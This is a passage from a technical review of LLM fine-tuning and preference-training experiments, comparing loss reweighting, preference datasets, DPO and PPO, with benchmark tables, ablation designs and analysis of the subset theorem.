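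Other results vary by model. In *GFT* (2026), DFT raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's scores on several mathematics benchmarks by up to 16 points but lowered most of another model's scores.

There is much less evidence from experiments that tune each loss equally. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the usual loss lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's AIME 2024 score from 6.7 to 2.5, possibly because the learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ was too high. Their sweep of four learning rates covers only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. *Aligning LLMs with Biomedical Knowledge using Balanced Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared four other reweighting losses with one shared training recipe, without tuning each loss separately. All four beat the usual loss, and the paper's own method beat all four.

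Tuning each method's hyperparameters separately can remove much of a new method's advantage. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) varied the learning rate and batch size for both plain SFT and a rival method, SDFT. With settings chosen for both learning the new task and retaining old skills, plain SFT was competitive with SDFT on two of three tasks. This doesn't refute DFT's gains, because SDFT is a different method, but those gains need the same kind of test.

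Sampling may also explain part of DFT's advantage. *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that DFT quickly concentrates nearly all the probability on the most likely next token. Wu and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so a model with more concentrated probabilities makes fewer random errors. Sampling from the plain SFT model at a lower temperature might recover some of the gain without retraining. Concentration can also make the model less likely to produce alternative solutions, which is a reason to test several attempts per problem as well as one, as *LP-SFT* (2026) does.

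### Running the ablation

A good starting design for testing prompt masking has eight conditions, crossing prompt weights of 0 and 1 with two length patterns and two dataset sizes. Prompts could be about ten times as long as responses in one length pattern and the reverse in the other, and the datasets could have 1,000 and 30,000 examples. For each combination of length pattern and dataset size, the two prompt weights should be compared on the same examples and for the same number of steps. If an effect appears, adding a weight of 0.1 shows whether a small amount of prompt loss is enough to produce it.

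The examples for both length patterns should come from one pool, as in Shi and colleagues' Tülu 2 experiments. Even then, the examples with long prompts may involve different tasks, such as summarising. A stricter test keeps the questions and answers the same and lengthens the prompts by adding background documents.

Each condition needs its own search for the peak learning rate, because the loss, response length and dataset size can all affect the best value. The studies above used rates between $5 \times 10^{-6}$ and $5 \times 10^{-5}$, so four rates across this range are a reasonable start for models of similar size. The best rate is the one that gives the highest accuracy on held-out tasks, since the values of different losses are not comparable. This search takes 32 runs, and repeating each condition at its best rate with five new seeds takes another 40.

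A simple control is to halve every token's weight in the masked loss and retrain with the same seed. With AdamW, the score should barely change, so a large difference points to a problem with the setup, such as gradient clipping that affects one run more than the other.

A test of DFT can use the same learning-rate search, but should vary how familiar the data are to the model. One dataset could contain responses from a domain where the base model already gives them high probability, and another could teach new facts. Comparing DFT with a loss that drops unlikely tokens would show whether DFT's particular weights matter, and testing every model at several temperatures would show how much of the gain comes from sampling.

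## Varying preference data, algorithm, reward model and prompts in one setup

Preference training uses preference data, an algorithm and, for PPO, a reward model and a set of training prompts. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) made the fullest early attempt to separate the effects of these four components in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They started from Tülu 2 13B, an SFT model built on Llama 2, and varied each component in turn. Their 11 benchmarks fall into six categories, and the overall score is the average of the six category scores, so truthfulness, which has one benchmark, counts as much as instruction following, which has three.

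### Fourteen preference datasets

Ivison and colleagues first trained the model with DPO on 14 datasets, counting two ways of labelling UltraFeedback separately. These are eight of the results:

| Preference data | Pairs | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 45.1 | 56.6 | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | 34,269 | 37.7 | 56.7 | 58.1 | 50.7 | 51.5 |
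| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 20,465 | 45.9 | 58.5 | 67.3 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| StackExchange | 500,000 | 39.6 | 67.4 | 92.6 | 44.6 | 57.8 |
| HelpSteer | 9,270 | 46.5 | 60.3 | 92.5 | 45.2 | 58.0 |
| HH-RLHF | 158,530 | 43.6 | 65.6 | 93.1 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
| Nectar | 180,099 | 43.2 | 68.2 | 93.1 | 47.8 | 59.2 |
| UltraFeedback, overall score | 60,908 | 46.5 | 67.6 | 92.1 | 51.1 | 60.3 |
| UltraFeedback, average of aspect scores | 60,908 | 45.9 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |

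Factuality hardly moved. It was 55.4 before DPO and between 54.7 and 55.7 after it, whichever dataset the model trained on.

The Chatbot Arena datasets contain votes by volunteers who compared two chatbots' responses. Training on the 2024 votes lowered the average score by 5.3 points, and safety accounts for the whole drop. Without that category, the model averages 50.2 and the SFT model 49.8, and the range across all 14 datasets shrinks from 9.5 points to 5.5. The researchers suggest that the volunteers tended to prefer more toxic responses. But the safety category combines a test for toxic text with a test of whether the model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, so voters who disliked refusals could also have contributed to the drop.

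These runs compare whole datasets, which differ in prompts, response writers, labels and size. Every run lasted three epochs, so the largest datasets had about 70 times as many training steps as the smallest. When the researchers cut StackExchange to 60,908 pairs for a later experiment, the truthfulness score fell from 67.4 to 56.2, about the level of the SFT model. Most of StackExchange's apparent benefit for truthfulness therefore depended on the amount of training.

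UltraFeedback allows closer comparisons because GPT-4 scored each response both overall and on separate aspects such as helpfulness and honesty. With the same prompts and pool of responses, choosing the pairs by the average of the aspect scores instead of the overall score raised the result by 0.7 points.

The researchers also built three sets of 10,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, using only responses from strong, middling or weak models. The averages were 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5 respectively. They conclude that GPT-4's labels matter more than the strength of the models that wrote the responses. The experiment supports the claim that strength matters little, but it did not vary the labels. Each set still paired a higher-scoring response with a lower-scoring one, so the model could learn from any of them which kind of response was better.

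### PPO and DPO on the same labels

For the second step, Ivison and colleagues trained with both PPO and DPO on five datasets, after cutting the three largest to 60,908 pairs, the size of UltraFeedback. PPO's reward model learned from the same pairs as DPO, and PPO used the prompts from those pairs. The table gives PPO's score minus DPO's:

| Dataset | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Average |
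|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 0.0 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 | +1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | +1.0 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | +5.4 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | +1.1 | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 | +1.2 |
| Mean | +1.3 | +2.9 | −2.5 | +2.3 | +0.7 |

PPO had a higher average than DPO on all five datasets, and the mean difference of 0.7 points is statistically significant. The category means are a less reliable guide to its effect. The gain in safety comes entirely from Chatbot Arena, where PPO lowered safety less than DPO did. Nectar contributes most of the gain in reasoning and more than half of the loss in truthfulness. Coding is the only category in which PPO scored higher than DPO on every dataset.

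The PPO models were also much more likely to write out their reasoning on mathematics problems without being shown how. This could explain some of the gain in reasoning. Asking the DPO models to work step by step would test this explanation.

The comparison uses the same labelled data for both algorithms but different amounts of compute. PPO on UltraFeedback took three days, plus about ten hours for the reward model, while DPO took nine hours. Other comparisons of the two algorithms have different results, partly because their tuning and data differ.

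### Larger reward models and targeted prompts

The third step was a two-by-two experiment that varied the reward model's size (13 or 70 billion parameters) and training data (UltraFeedback or a mix of six datasets with about 260,000 pairs). The researchers used each reward model in PPO and also to pick the best of 16 responses from the SFT model, which tests the reward model without any further training.

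| Reward model | Gain from picking the best of 16 | GSM8K after PPO | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 5.8 | 53.0 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mix | 7.3 | 51.0 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 10.3 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mix | 9.5 | 51.5 | 61.8 |

All three alternatives to the 13B UltraFeedback reward model were better at picking responses, but only one raised the average after PPO, by 0.6 points. Ivison and colleagues report that a larger reward model mainly helps with GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The table also shows that this gain depended on the reward model's training data, which their summary omits. Going from 13B to 70B raised GSM8K by 5.0 points with UltraFeedback but by only 0.5 with the mix.

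The larger reward models also used a lower β, 0.0325 instead of 0.05, because each size worked best at a different value. With the 13B model, lowering β reduced the overall score but kept improving the AlpacaEval 2 score, probably because GPT-4 both labelled the reward model's training data and judged the benchmark.

The last factor was the set of prompts used for PPO. Training on prompts from GSM8K's own training set, with a 70B reward model, raised the GSM8K score from 46 to 62, a clear case of training on the test task. The 13B UltraFeedback reward model did worse with mathematics prompts than with ordinary ones, possibly because it could not accurately score responses to unfamiliar questions. Adding mathematics and coding prompts to a general set while keeping its size fixed lowered the overall average by 0.3 to 0.7 points with all four reward models.

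They repeated part of the work on Llama 3 8B. PPO again beat DPO, by 64.9 to 64.1, and a 70B reward model raised the score to 65.8. But the mixed prompts, which had lowered the Llama 2 model's score by 0.4 points with the same kind of reward model, lowered the Llama 3 model's score by 6.9. The effect of the prompts therefore depended on the base model or on how well the settings suited it.

### Do the data matter most?

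Ivison and colleagues rank preference data as the most important ingredient, followed by the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts. In ranking data above the algorithm, they compare a range of 9.5 points across 14 datasets with a mean difference of 0.7 points between two algorithms.

Trying more options tends to produce a wider range. If the scores for datasets and algorithms were random draws from the same normal distribution, the expected range among 14 datasets would be about three times that between two algorithms. The observed ratio is about 14, so the number of options explains only part of it. The range also depends on how much the options differ. The datasets include votes scraped from websites and ratings by GPT-4, whereas PPO and DPO are two ways of pursuing the same objective. Adding a poor algorithm to the study would have made the choice of algorithm look more important,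 even if the scores for PPO and DPO stayed the same.

For a developer, the value of better data depends on what the data replace:

| Change | Gain in average |
|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena 2024 to UltraFeedback, DPO | 9.5 |
| Nectar to UltraFeedback at equal size, DPO | 2.6 |
| Overall to aspect scores in UltraFeedback, DPO | 0.7 |
| DPO to PPO, mean of five datasets | 0.7 |
| DPO to PPO on UltraFeedback | 1.2 |

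A team that already has one of the better datasets might therefore gain about as much from changing the algorithm as from improving the labels.

The study provides good evidence on how preference dataset and algorithm interact. The five datasets rank in the same order under DPO and PPO, and the best leads the worst by 6.3 points under both. Most other interactions are unknown because the study did not cross the preference datasets with different base models or SFT mixtures. The researchers also tuned DPO and PPO in pilot runs on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, so the settings may suit the other datasets less well.

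### UltraMix and the effect of doubtful labels

More recent experiments give a smaller range. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) trained eight SFT models with DPO on five public datasets, kept the training settings fixed for each model, and tested the results on 14 benchmarks. An independent reward model also scored both responses in every pair. In four of the datasets, it scored the rejected response higher in 20% to 30% of pairs. Code-Preference-Pairs, where the rejected code contains deliberately inserted bugs, had fewer such pairs.

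The table gives the averages for two of the models. "Filtered" means that training used only the pairs where the reward model agreed with the label. ORPO-mix is a dataset named after the ORPO loss, but the loss used here is DPO.

| Preference data | Pairs before filtering | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama, filtered | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 50.1 | – | 56.6 | – |
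| TuluDPO | 272,898 | 54.0 | 54.9 | 59.6 | 60.5 |
| ORPO-mix | 44,218 | 52.1 | 53.0 | 58.5 | 59.1 |
| UltraFeedback | about 60,000 | 51.4 | 52.9 | 58.4 | 59.0 |
| HelpSteer2 | 10,681 | 50.4 | 51.4 | 57.0 | 58.6 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | about 55,000 | 50.2 | 50.6 | 58.1 | 58.8 |

The best and worst datasets are 3.8 points apart for Llama and 2.5 for Qwen, and even these gaps may be partly due to the setup. The fixed settings came from the Tülu 3 recipe, which its developers had tuned for TuluDPO, and an epoch of TuluDPO has 25 times as many pairs as an epoch of HelpSteer2.

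The base model also affected the results. Training on the code pairs raised both models' scores on the HumanEval coding test by about 12 points. It lowered Llama's score on the ARC-Challenge science questions by 9.9 points, while Qwen's rose slightly.

Filtering improved all ten averages, by 0.5 to 1.5 points, although it left fewer pairs to train on. This is fairly good evidence that doubtful labels hurt performance. The evidence would be stronger with a control that removed the same number of pairs at random, because shorter training could also help if the fixed learning rate was too high.

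Djuhera and colleagues then combined the five datasets into UltraMix, which has 190,000 pairs, 81% of them from TuluDPO. They kept pairs with a clear prompt and a chosen response that the reward model scored highly and above the rejected one. The first version had 170,000 pairs, and models trained on it did poorly on coding and instruction following, so they added 17,000 pairs in mathematics and code, and later 3,000 more for instruction following.

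UltraMix beat TuluDPO by 1.1 to 2.5 points on all eight models, with 30% fewer preference pairs. Some of that lead may come from revising the mixture after seeing scores on the same benchmarks. For Llama and Qwen, filtering TuluDPO alone gave between a third and a half of the gain.

It is hard to tell which part of the recipe produced the rest of the gain. On Llama, the full recipe scored 56.0, the recipe without the reward filter 52.9, and the reward filter alone 51.7. The paper has no baseline run on the unfiltered pool of all five datasets, so we can't calculate what each filter adds. Adding the last 3,000 pairs seems to have raised Llama's average by 0.7 points, but UltraFeedback's share of the mixture also fell from 9.2% to 4.4% at that step, a larger drop than so few additions could cause.

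### Learning from the gap between two weak responses

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* proposes that a model can improve by learning from the difference between the two responses in a preference pair, even if both are worse than its own. The simplest experiment used the number of bold section headings as a stand-in for quality. Before training, Llama 3.2 3B wrote an average of 5.9 headings per response.

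| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, both responses with 3 headings | 6.1 |

SFT moved the model towards the examples, while DPO moved it far beyond them in the direction of the preference. The reversed and equal pairs are good controls because they rule out a general effect of DPO training. DPO can therefore teach a model the direction of a preference without teaching it how far to go, as this model put nearly every word in bold.

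The paper proves a related result for logistic regression, where each model is a direction in a space with many dimensions. A model's accuracy depends only on the cosine of the angle between its direction and the true one. A student learns to prefer the labels of teacher $\theta_c$ to those of a weaker teacher $\theta_r$, and on average each update moves it along

$$\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}.$$

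If the teachers' cosines are 0.3 and 0.1, this step has a component of $0.3 - 0.1 = 0.2$ in the true direction, even if the student's cosine is 0.8. The rest of the step consists of the teachers' errors. When there are many dimensions, these are usually almost unrelated to the student's errors, but they accumulate, so training has to stop early enough.

The large-scale test started from the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B and kept the Tülu 3 preference prompts. In the original data, strong models wrote the responses and GPT-4o chose between them. The new data always preferred the response of Qwen2.5 3B to that of Qwen2.5 1.5B, a method Olmo 3's developers later adopted with other models. A further run had GPT-4o relabel the new pairs, which separates the effect of the writers from that of the labels:

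| Response writers | Labels | Average of 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 57.2 |
| Strong models | GPT-4o | 63.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B and 1.5B | GPT-4o | 62.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B and 1.5B | Larger model preferred | 63.4 |

Using weaker writers lowered the score by 0.1 points, and using the cheaper labels raised it by 0.5. The top score is the best of five seeds, so all three datasets probably did about equally well.

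To study the size of the gap, the researchers made 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen2.5 models, and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. Scores after DPO rose with the average rating gap until it reached about 0.55, then levelled off. Improving the chosen responses helped little once the model writing them was as good as the model being trained. This held even though the comparison favoured stronger writing models by using each one's best dataset, which was picked from six for the 72B model but was the only one available for the 1.5B model.

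The gap is not independent of quality, however. It equals the chosen response's rating $q_c$ minus the rejected one's, $q_r$, so a dataset with a wide gap usually has weak rejected responses. One way to examine this is to fit

$$\text{score} = a + b\,q_c - c\,q_r.$$

If only the gap matters, $b$ and $c$ should be equal. If $c$ is much larger, the benefit comes from having a poor response to avoid. The levelling off also means a straight line can fit only the datasets with smaller gaps.

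Training on pairs with a positive gap can make a model worse. Tülu was worse than before DPO when it was trained to prefer the 72B model's responses to those of the 32B or 14B model. The log-probabilities of both responses fell during this training, so the model may have been unlearning good responses. Selecting individual pairs by their gap can also lower scores. When Djuhera and colleagues kept only the 40% of HelpSteer3 pairs with the widest reward gaps, the average score fell by 1.1 points for Llama and 0.7 for Qwen. Keeping every pair in which the chosen response scored higher raised the average by 0.7 and 0.4 points, respectively. The stricter filter also left less data, so the wider gaps may not have caused the drop.

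### Safety can fall while the average rises

The 11 benchmarks in the Tülu experiment include no safety tests. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* reports these separately, as refusal of harmful requests and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals):

| Preference data | Refusal | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 96.2 | 90.1 |
| Tülu 3 data | 95.6 | 79.1 |
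| Qwen2.5 3B over 1.5B | 96.3 | 74.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 96.5 | 82.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 96.1 | 89.2 |

The dataset that produced the best general average also reduced jailbreak resistance the most. The paper attributes this to Qwen2.5 3B being easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B model, so the data favours the worse model's responses on this skill. This can't fully explain the drop, because Llama 3.2 3B resists jailbreaks better than the 1B model, and preferring its responses still lowered the score by 8.1 points. All four datasets use Tülu 3 prompts, and the paper suggests that models may learn little about safety from them. Adding prompts that resemble jailbreaks, while keeping the same response-writing models and labelling method, would test this.

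### Changing one part of the preference data at a time

A preference dataset combines prompts, responses and labels, and a developer can vary each of them separately:

| To test | Prompts | Responses | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Same | The same two responses per prompt | From two different judges |
| Response writers | Same | From two different pairs of models | From one judge with the same instructions |
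| Prompts | From two different sources | From the same pair of models | From one judge with the same instructions |

For the label test, the developer should fix both responses before any judge labels them. If each judge picks a pair from a larger pool, as happened with the two versions of UltraFeedback, the responses change along with the labels. It also helps to count the disagreements, because a small effect on the score may only mean that few labels changed. GPT-4o's labels matched the rule of preferring the larger model's response in 80.5% of pairs, so switching between these labels in a dataset of 60,000 pairs would reverse only 11,700.

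Changing which models write the responses usually changes both the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses and the response lengths. Chosen responses average 709 tokens in the Qwen2.5 3B data and 444 in the original Tülu 3 data, so the same number of pairs contains different amounts of text. To separate the effect of the gap from that of response quality, a developer can keep the chosen responses and replace the rejected ones with those of weaker models, then keep the rejected responses and vary the chosen ones.

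Testing the effect of doubtful preference labels requires four training runs: one with all pairs unchanged, one with the doubtful pairs removed, one with the same number of randomly chosen pairs removed, and one with the doubtful labels reversed. The fourth run uses the same prompts and responses as the first, so the two differ only in those labels.

Testing every combination of two options for each of the three parts takes eight datasets, or 40 runs if each dataset is tested with five seeds, not counting any search for learning rates. The five datasets in Ivison and colleagues' study ranked in the same order under DPO and PPO, so a developer who plans to use PPO could reasonably make the first selection with DPO, which needs much less compute, and repeat only the closest comparisons with PPO.

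## Why published comparisons of PPO and DPO disagree

PPO beat DPO by only 0.7 points on average in Ivison and colleagues' experiments. Other studies have found much larger differences, and not always in PPO's favour. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) report in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that PPO outperformed DPO in all their experiments. Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) compared 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs for *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*. They placed DPO and its variant IPO in the top group and PPO outside it.

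Neither result fits the claim made in the 2023 paper that introduced DPO. According to Yang and colleagues, that paper claimed that DPO optimises the same objective as RLHF, which would suggest roughly equal results. By early 2024, DPO models often led academic benchmarks, although the developers of ChatGPT and Claude had used PPO. Xu and colleagues tried to explain this discrepancy with a theorem and experiments.

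### The subset theorem

The theorem concerns the models that PPO and DPO can produce from a given preference dataset. It assumes that PPO's reward model fits the data as well as possible, that PPO then reaches the exact optimum, and that DPO minimises its loss. Under these assumptions, the theorem states that DPO can produce every model PPO can, and some that PPO cannot.

One half follows from the derivation of DPO. If $r$ is a best-fitting reward, the RLHF optimum for $r$ has a DPO loss equal to the reward-model loss of $r$. No model can have a lower DPO loss, because its $\beta\, \ell$ is also a possible reward, and no reward fits better than $r$.

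Xu and colleagues give an example with three responses and a single preference pair, in which $y_1$ is chosen and $y_2$ is rejected. The reference model never produces the third response, $y_3$.

| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A DPO solution | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| The PPO solution | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the trained model gives $y_1$ probability $a$ and $y_2$ probability $b$, the DPO loss is $\log\big(1 + (b/a)^\beta\big)$, because the two reference probabilities are equal and cancel. This loss is zero whenever $b = 0$ and $a > 0$, even if the model produces $y_3$ 90% of the time. PPO can't reach that solution, because the RLHF optimum multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, and the reference probability of $y_3$ is zero.

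### What changes if the third response is merely unlikely

A language model normally gives every token some probability, so it also gives some to every response. Suppose the reference probabilities are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01. The DPO loss is the same as before, but the RLHF optimum now satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(y_3)}{\pi(y_1)} = \frac{0.01}{0.495}\, e^{(r_3 - r_1)/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, this ratio is 9 if the reward model scores $y_3$ 0.61 points higher than $y_1$. The data doesn't rule this out, since $y_3$ appears in no pair. As the score of $y_2$ falls, the RLHF optimum approaches the same probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 that only DPO could reach before. Even if the reference probability of $y_3$ were one in a billion, a lead of 2.2 points over $y_1$ would be enough.

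The same argument works whenever the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability. Any model $\pi$ that minimises the DPO loss is then also the RLHF optimum for the reward $\beta\, \ell_\pi$, which fits the data equally well. The two sets are therefore the same (allowing for limits where a probability approaches zero), so neither is a proper subset of the other.

The methods still differ in practice. PPO learns only from responses it samples, so it would almost never encounter a one-in-a-billion response during training, whatever its reward, but DPO can shift probability to responses that nobody has sampled or scored. A second toy experiment in the same paper shows this with eight prompts, eight responses and small neural networks. For one response missing from the data, DPO raised the probability from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated such responses, but PPO kept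 their probabilities low. This experiment is better evidence than the three-response example because the reference model could already produce the response, though it is a single small case.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, criticise the three-response example for other reasons. The example allows DPO's implicit reward to be arbitrarily wrong and assumes that raters always prefer $y_1$. In their version, the implicit reward is only slightly too low for the first two responses. If the error is 0.01 and $\beta = 0.1$, both probabilities are multiplied by $e^{-0.1} = 0.905$, and the lost 9.5% goes to $y_3$. The KL divergence is then infinite if the reference model never produces $y_3$, but finite otherwise.

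Song and colleagues also prove that RLHF needs weaker coverage assumptions than DPO. If the learned reward always lies between $-R$ and $R$, the KL divergence of the RLHF optimum is at most $2R/\beta$. This bound can be very loose. Xu and colleagues clipped rewards at 20 and used $\beta = 0.1$, which gives a bound of 400, whereas the DPO models that Song and colleagues trained to summarise text had divergences of only 45 and 69.

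Better coverage removes the ambiguity. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO has a single optimum if the reference model and the process that selects pairs both cover every response. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) proves that DPO and RLHF share an optimum whenever a best-fitting reward exists. The three-response example has no best-fitting reward, because widening the gap between $y_1$ and $y_2$ always improves the fit.

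The theorem is still influential. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, an October 2026 tutorial, repeats the theorem and the example, and concludes that reinforcement learning appears to be a necessary step after pretraining. The theorem is too weak to support that conclusion for models that give every response some probability, so the case for PPO has to rest on experiments.

### Three settings that made PPO work

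Xu and colleagues found that PPO's results depended heavily on three implementation details:

- **Advantage normalisation** rescales the advantages in a batch to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which keeps the size of updates steady.
- **Large batches** average each update over more responses. The basic version used 64 responses per batch, and the default for the main experiments was 512.
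- **A moving reference model** slowly follows the model under training, as an exponential moving average of its weights, instead of staying frozen.

They added these to PPO one after another. The APPS column gives the percentage of programming problems solved within 5 attempts, and the CodeContests column gives the percentage solved within 1,000.

| Training | Dialogue reward | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
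|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.532 | 38.6 | 3.9 | 12.0 |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0 | 1.1 | 7.7 |
| With advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1 | 4.6 | 15.4 |
| With large batches as well | 0.716 | 42.3 | 7.5 | 19.6 |
| With a moving reference as well | 0.718 | 44.4 | 9.1 | 21.4 |

The settings barely mattered for dialogue but were crucial for code. On the introductory APPS problems, an iterative version of DPO scored 34.2. Basic PPO scored 16 points lower, while PPO with all three settings scored 10 points higher. Two careful researchers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about PPO on the same task, depending on which settings they used. Because the settings were added in a fixed order, the table doesn't show how much each would help alone.

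The moving reference model also changes PPO's objective. The KL penalty no longer measures distance from the SFT model, so the final model can drift further from it at the same $\beta$. Offline DPO keeps its reference model frozen, so the two methods differ in objective as well as algorithm when they are compared.

### Dialogue and code in the first study

For dialogue, Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences between assistant responses. They compared PPO with ordinary offline DPO and with iterative DPO, in which the model generates new responses, a reward model labels them, and the latest model becomes the next reference model. Scored by a separate reward model, offline DPO got 0.611, iterative DPO 0.678 and PPO 0.718.

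Direct comparisons were closer. On 100 prompts, GPT-4 preferred PPO's response 42 times and offline DPO's 30 times, with 28 ties. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 20% of the time. Human raters preferred PPO by 45 to 29, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 8% of the time under the same assumption. They preferred PPO to iterative DPO by only 38 to 33.

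The results on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety, need more care. When both responses in a pair were safe, the researchers marked the more helpful one as chosen. In all other pairs they chose the safer one. In the main results for Llama 2, PPO scored +1.69 on helpfulness and DPO −2.86. But the DPO figures are those of a run that excluded every pair with two safe responses, which were the only pairs where helpfulness decided the label. PPO had trained on all pairs. An appendix gives results for both methods with each filter:

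| Preference data | Helpfulness, PPO | Helpfulness, DPO | Safe responses, PPO | Safe responses, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1.69 | −1.62 | 99.5% | 71.8% |
| Without pairs of two unsafe responses | 5.88 | 2.46 | 92.6% | 80.8% |
| Also without pairs of two safe responses | −8.04 | −2.86 | 94.9% | 95.8% |

With both filters, DPO does better on both measures. But PPO's advantage on the full data remains when both methods start from the same model. The DPO runs in the table started from a model with extra SFT on safe responses, and the PPO run on all pairs did not. When PPO started from that model too, its helpfulness rose to 4.47 and its safety rate to 99.6%.

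For code, the researchers trained Code Llama models of three sizes on APPS and the largest on CodeContests. The CodeContests score here is the percentage of problems solved when the model writes 1,000 programs, screens them on public tests and submits ten.

| Task and model size | SFT | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS introductory, 7B | 30.0 | 20.9 | 29.4 |
| APPS introductory, 13B | 33.7 | 33.0 | 36.4 |
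| APPS introductory, 34B | 38.6 | 34.2 | 44.4 |
| CodeContests, 34B | 15.2 | 3.2 | 22.4 |

PPO beat iterative DPO in every row of the results table, but it didn't improve on SFT for the smallest model. Offline DPO scored zero on CodeContests and produced many meaningless code snippets. This failure probably reflects problems with that training run more than the limits of DPO.

The tuning was also uneven. The researchers trained DPO with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ throughout and searched only over batch size, plus three values of $\beta$ on two of the tasks. PPO used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and benefited from the three-setting study. On code, PPO trained for 16 epochs, with the best checkpoint chosen on validation data, while DPO trained for one epoch, by the end of which its performance had already deteriorated. A lower learning rate might have prevented the deterioration.

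DPO was also far more sensitive to the starting model. With a 13-billion-parameter model on APPS, it solved 0.24% of problems when it started from the pretrained model and 12.8% when it started from the SFT model. PPO solved 13.8% and 15.1% from the same two starting models, respectively. Skipping SFT would therefore have widened PPO's lead from 2.3 points to 13.6.

### Seventeen algorithms on a small model

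Spangher and colleagues started every run from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model already trained for that run's task. Two of the three tasks were to summarise posts from the same Reddit dataset, one with a learned reward model and the other with a rule that combines word overlap with a length penalty. The third task used HH-RLHF, also with a learned reward model.

Each algorithm had the same tuning budget of 27 combinations, made from three values for each of three settings. Two of the settings were the learning rate and the weight of the KL penalty. The third depended on the algorithm, and for PPO it was the sampling temperature, set to 1, 1.5 or 2. The grid included none of the three settings that had fixed PPO's poor performance on code.

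A 2-billion-parameter model and a 7-billion-parameter model then judged how often each tuned model beat the SFT model on 200 prompts. These are some of the win rates:

| Algorithm | Summaries, 2B judge | Summaries, 7B judge | Dialogue, 2B judge | Dialogue, 7B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 54% | 58% | 57% | 59% |
| DPO | 62% | 69% | 67% | 69% |
| IPO | 66% | 69% | 48% | 51% |
| GRPO | 65% | 75% | 63% | 68% |
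| REINFORCE with baseline | 66% | 69% | 64% | 69% |

DPO beat PPO in all four columns. IPO was in the top group only for summaries, and it did worse than PPO on dialogue. With the 7B judge, DPO's lead over PPO was 10 or 11 points. If the two win rates are treated as independent, the standard error of each lead is about 5 points, so each lead is just over twice its standard error. This calculation doesn't include variation between training seeds or correct for the many algorithms compared.

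The researchers put the judge's accuracy at about 70%. If its mistakes were random, a model that truly won a share $q$ of comparisons would have a measured win rate of

$$w = 0.7q + 0.3(1 - q) = 0.3 + 0.4q.$$

If the judge's mistakes were random, the measured win rate could hardly exceed 70%, even for a model that always won, and an 11-point lead would correspond to a true lead of about 27 points. But GRPO's measured rate is 75%. Chance could explain the excess only if GRPO won nearly every comparison, so the mistakes are probably not random. The judge may favour certain styles, in which case the correction doesn't apply and the true lead could be larger or smaller.

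The DPO in this study is online, meaning it collects new preferences during training, whereas the method derived in 2023 is offline. Its loss may also differ. The best DPO runs for summaries used $\beta = 0$, which would make the original loss 0.693 for every model, so training would not change the model. The paper describes $\beta$ as a weight that keeps the model close to the SFT model, so it must enter the loss in some other way. The paper also lists $5 \times 10^{-7}$ as the best learning rate for several algorithms, although that value is missing from the stated grid.

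### Which disagreements are real

| | Xu and colleagues | Spangher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 7B; Code Llama 7B to 34B | Gemma 2B |
| Tasks | Dialogue and programming | Summaries and dialogue |
| Held fixed | Starting model on HH-RLHF and code; data and starting model varied on SafeRLHF | Starting model and reward model for each task |
| Meaning of "DPO" | Offline, with an iterative version tested separately | Online |
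| DPO tuning | Batch size; a few values of β | 27 combinations |
| PPO tuning | Three implementation settings; a few values of β; best checkpoint | 27 combinations, without those three settings |
| Measures | Reward models, GPT-4 and people on 100 prompts, programs that pass tests | Win rate over SFT on 200 prompts, with two AI judges |
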